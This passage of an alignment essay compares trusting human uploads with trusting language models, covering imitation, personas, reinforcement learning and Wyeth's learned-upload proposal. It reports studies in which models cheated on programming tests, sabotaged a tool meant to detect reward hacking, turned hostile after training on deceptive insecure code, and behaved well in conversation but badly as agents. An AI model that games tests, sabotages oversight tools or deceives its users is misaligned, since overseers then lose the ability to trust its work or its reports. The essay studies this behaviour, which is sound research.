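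Cohen and Hutter (2025) still think imitation is safe enough. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including one by Christiano and two by Yudkowsky. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few people with that power would accept human extinction, so a program that predicted such behaviour would be making a very basic mistake about people.

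This argument is strong for a system that only imitates humans and does so accurately. It depends on the imitator staying accurate in situations no human has been in, such as running thousands of copies of itself. It also doesn't cover a system that developers have trained further to get results.

### Motives learned from text

The argument for "uploads first" assumed that an emulation keeps the motives of the person it copies. For a language model, the corresponding claim needs more steps:

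1. People's writing reveals enough about decent motives for a network to learn how a decent person behaves.
2. Post-training makes the network behave like such a person.
3. Nothing else in the network has aims that determine what the system does.
4. The decent behaviour continues in new situations and under further training.

A perfect upload satisfies the first three automatically, because it doesn't learn its character from evidence and no separate system is playing that character. Only the last is in doubt, since an upload's values might change as it learns or as other people edit it.

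Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the most confident case for trusting AI in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that developers have far more control over a network than parents or police have over people, because developers can adjust every weight, test the same model in thousands of invented situations and start again if they don't like the result. Backpropagation will also tend to remove any secret plan that makes the network perform worse in training. Belrose and Pope think that moral judgements are so common in human writing, and so easy to learn, that a network will acquire them before it is capable of deceiving anyone. They estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent.

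Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic. Belrose responded in the comments that the argument requires only that developers align the AI by optimising its insides directly, rather than by rewarding and punishing it as one would a person. Future AI need not be anything like a language model. On this view, the likeness to human writers helps but isn't essential. The same reasoning would apply to an upload, since its operators could also adjust every simulated synapse, but each adjustment would make it less like the person they had chosen to trust.

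A critical reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, grants that an AI will easily predict what people want, but expects it to care about things that match people's wishes only in the situations it was trained on. The reply gives the example of birth control. Evolution selected motives that led our ancestors to have children, yet people who understand this still use contraception. In the discussion of that reply, Pope answered that its author had misunderstood the term "white box" in his essay, which has almost nothing to do with being able to interpret a network.

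Pope is right that training can change weights that nobody understands. But training can only correct faults that affect behaviour during training. If an AI cares about the wrong thing and this doesn't affect its behaviour until it has more power, backpropagation can't correct the fault before then.

A network can learn about values without adopting them. In their persona account, Marks and colleagues suggest that it needn't adopt them, as long as it keeps writing the words and actions of a character who has them. This gives developers a reason to follow their recommendation and add admirable AI characters to the training text, so that the Assistant can be modelled on them.

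They admit they don't know how complete this account is. Post-training might also give the network goals beyond writing plausible text, in which case some of what the system does would not come from the Assistant.

### The actress and her lines

Yudkowsky compared a predictor with an actress who can play you without being like you. Zack Davis uses a similar comparison in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between Simplicia, who finds the good sense of language models reassuring, and Doomimir, who doesn't. Doomimir imagines people capturing an alien and making her perform in a play. She might learn to sing, dance and deliver her lines perfectly, but the director couldn't conclude from her character's obedience that she wouldn't rebel after the show.

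This shows that a kind performance doesn't prove the performer is kind, but it doesn't show that language models contain a performer with aims beyond the performance. The alien had a life and wishes before anyone gave her a script, while a network starts with random weights and has no aims until training produces some. Training might produce a system that has some other aim and predicts text as a means to it. It might also produce a huge collection of habits for continuing text, in which any planning belongs to the characters. So far, it has been easier to get a pretrained model to plan by having it write as a good planner would than by giving it a text so hard to predict that it must plan for itself.

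An upload of Anna could also pretend, as Anna can, for example by writing warmly to a cousin she resents. But people have long experience of how human beings pretend, and an upload would pretend in the same ways, at least at first. If a language model contains something that is playing a human character, nobody has experience of how that thing pretends.

### Wyeth's plan to learn an upload

Cole Wyeth, a researcher on the theory of AI, tries to make the imitator more like the person and less like an actress playing her. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he starts from the idea that a person could scan her own brain, run a faster copy and expect the copy to stay on her side. He suspects this may be the only way for a weaker agent to get a stronger one that shares its aims. He divides the idea into four claims.

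| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can share its original's aims almost perfectly, even if these concern only the original's welfare. |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's aims unless it contains an emulation of her. |
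| Strong upload necessity | No perfectly aligned successor is possible unless it is an emulation. |

Wyeth is confident that weak sufficiency holds. He thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people but not others, and that an emulation would have to keep studying its original to stay close to her. He finds strong necessity plausible, partly because many clever people have looked for another method without finding a convincing one. He also thinks a person's values may be nearly as complicated as her whole mind, so that applying them exactly would require running the mind.

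Since nobody can yet scan a human brain in enough detail, he proposes to learn one by imitation. He accepts that this could produce an actress, because predicting Anna can take far more computation than behaving like her. A program that behaved like Anna could write a letter in a single run. But to score well in training, an imitator must give the probability of each thing she might write. To estimate the probability of a reply she would choose only once in 10,000 times, the program would have to run tens of thousands of times. Training therefore favours shortcuts over running Anna, and these shortcuts may behave differently from her in new situations.

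Wyeth proposes making Anna easier to predict by giving the imitator recordings of her brain and body as well as her surroundings. If the recordings nearly determined what she was about to do, one run would be enough, and a simulation of her would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the imitator might simply read her decision from the recording, so the researchers would gradually supply older recordings, which would make it work out more of her thinking itself. They would start with an untrained network, because a large language model adapted in this way might be smarter than Anna before it had learned to be like her.

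In a note added later, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is separating the prediction of a person from the prediction of the rest of the world. If Anna is about to open a letter from her cousin, predicting her next words well requires predicting what he wrote. Researchers would have to keep her in a very carefully constructed environment and record everything that reached her.

Wyeth's imitator would also be slower and more expensive than an ordinary language model trained by reinforcement learning. One commenter imagines a company that uses only uploaded humans having to compete with one that builds minds with a working memory of a million items. Wyeth replies that laws might forbid reckless designs, or that emulations might find a safe way to improve themselves. Supporters of "uploads first" need the same hopes for the second transition.

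Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical problems of AI, objects in the comments that the claim of necessity depends on a disputed view of ethics. If there are facts about how to turn someone's vague and conflicting wishes into definite preferences, an AI could use them without running the person. The emulation might even do worse, because it might lack the ability or desire to discover those facts. Wyeth answers that his plan works either way, since uploads would have plenty of time for philosophy once the immediate danger was over.

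Wei Dai also worries about what uploads would do with that time. People might do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies, or waste most of them. Choosing uploads for their skill in philosophy would produce an unrepresentative group, with a far higher proportion of atheists than the world population. He would rather pause AI until people understand how to solve such problems, though he thinks carefully chosen uploads might be acceptable. Wyeth says that good government could prevent the worst outcomes, and that he worries less about wasting 10 or 20 per cent of the universe's potential than about everyone dying.

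Wei Dai's technical objection is that Wyeth needs a theory of how networks generalise to unfamiliar situations, and distribution shift is a notorious unsolved problem. Wyeth thinks the problem is tractable. If he is wrong, his learned upload has much the same weakness as a language model, though the brain recordings should still make it a better copy of one person.

His claims about necessity count against trusting language models. The best digital twins capture only a small part of what makes one person different from another, so no present assistant comes close to containing an emulation of its user. But Wei Dai also asks why people should aim for perfect alignment when an AI that cared a little about humans might keep them alive and comfortable. Wyeth's own fallback for uploads is that they would care about their originals "at least a little bit". If that is enough for an upload, it should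 be enough for a language model, which might meet the same standard without being a copy of anyone.

### When rewards replace imitation

Byrnes developed a different objection in *Foom & Doom*, a series of posts from 2025. He accepts that imitation has made language models fairly safe. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people write, and these predictions become its own behaviour, whereas a person can predict a rude man's next insult without being moved to say it. Language models therefore picked up human-like conduct without the drives that produce it in people. Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning shapes more of a model's behaviour, because it selects whatever earns a reward, whether or not any person would do it.

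A standard formula shows how this could happen. Developers often train a model to get a high reward while charging it a penalty for moving away from its earlier output distribution. If *p*(*y*) is the earlier probability of an answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β sets the size of the penalty, the ideal result is

*π*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where *π*(*y*) is the new probability. Suppose a model that imitates people solves a programming task honestly 99.9 per cent of the time and cheats the rest of the time. Cheating earns one extra point of reward because it always passes the automatic tests. With β = 1, the trained model should cheat about 0.3 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, it should cheat about 96 per cent of the time.

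The formula also gives a reason for optimism, because two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. Anything the reward ignores should therefore stay as human as before. If the reward depends only on whether the model's code passes tests, the model's politeness and its views on slavery shouldn't change. But real training doesn't keep these separate, because the same weights produce all of them.

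### Insecure code and cheating on tests

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. They then asked it eight open-ended questions on unrelated subjects. About 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers had picked those eight questions, and the effect was smaller on a broader set and in the open models they tried.

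Their controls help explain the result. A model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the hostility, and it mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone.

The persona account would predict this, by a calculation like the earlier one about tea and coffee. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being decent and 1 per cent to its being malicious, and that a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code. The probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 17 per cent after one example and 80 per cent after two. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability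 stays at 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and training adjusts weights rather than doing this calculation, but the pattern matches the controls.

Researchers at OpenAI found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was strong after such training. The same pattern was active when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening it changed how hostile the model was. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make the model behave well again.

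Fine-tuning on deliberately bad examples is an artificial test, since few developers would do it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used conditions closer to ordinary post-training. They gave a pretrained model documents describing methods of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew were open to cheating.

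At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases, though nobody had trained it to do so. Ordinary safety training with conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

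The most effective remedy was to add a sentence to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to be a bully and learning to play one in a school play.

### A change of character or a shallow copy?

Supporters of the persona account can cite these results as evidence that the models are quite human-like. We also judge character from small acts, and would trust a colleague less in general if we caught him hiding flaws in a customer's software. The models seem to have learned that deceit, cruelty and contempt often go together in people, and to draw on this when trained towards one of them. The permission experiment is particularly hard to explain if the model only learned a habit of writing bad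 code, because it wrote bad code with or without permission.

The same results also show how shallow the copy is. Many programmers have cut corners or worked for dishonest employers without coming to believe that machines should enslave humanity. A person's decency comes from many sources, including affection, habit, fear of shame and memories of being hurt, and a few thousand coding exercises would leave most of these unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on one narrow task changed its answers about dinner guests, boredom and the future of humanity. If a few hundred examples can restore its good behaviour, that behaviour probably wasn't very secure in the first place.

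These readings are compatible because they address different questions. Knowledge of human character helps to predict which way a model will change, but not how much pressure it can take before it changes. Supporters of uploads hope that a copy of a trustworthy person will react in familiar ways and be hard to corrupt, and their case needs both. The experiments suggest that language models react in familiar ways but are not hard to corrupt.

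Anthropic's safety training result is the most troubling for the persona account because the model behaved differently in conversation and at work. If one decent character were in charge everywhere, good conduct in conversation would be a sign of good conduct at work. People can also be kind at home and ruthless in business, but the result means that developers can't establish a model's character by talking to it, just as friends on the telephone couldn't check everything about Moravec's mimic.

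### Further training and edited emulations

A faithful emulation of a contract lawyer could start work as soon as she was running. She would already know what a client is, want to be paid and be able to tell an urgent request from a joke. Her operators wouldn't need to reward or correct her to turn her into an agent, so they could leave her motives unchanged. A pretrained language model needs post-training to become useful, and that training also does much to determine its character and how far it departs from human conduct.

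Evidence about pretraining isn't enough to show that an assistant is trustworthy. Developers would also need to show that its good character survived everything they did after pretraining, including training on tasks where cheating is rewarded. With a faithful upload, they could rely on what people already knew about the original person, at least until the upload's own experiences changed her.

That advantage lasts only as long as nobody edits her. Suppose the lawyer's owner makes 1,000 copies of her, alters their synapses at random, keeps whichever wins the most cases, and repeats this many times. The final winner might hide evidence from the court, and she might start deceiving her friends too. Dishonesty might spread less in her than in a language model, because the drives and memories behind her decency are still in the copied brain, but nobody has an emulation to test this on. Her owner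 could no longer trust her just because of the original woman's character, and would have to test her as developers test a language model.
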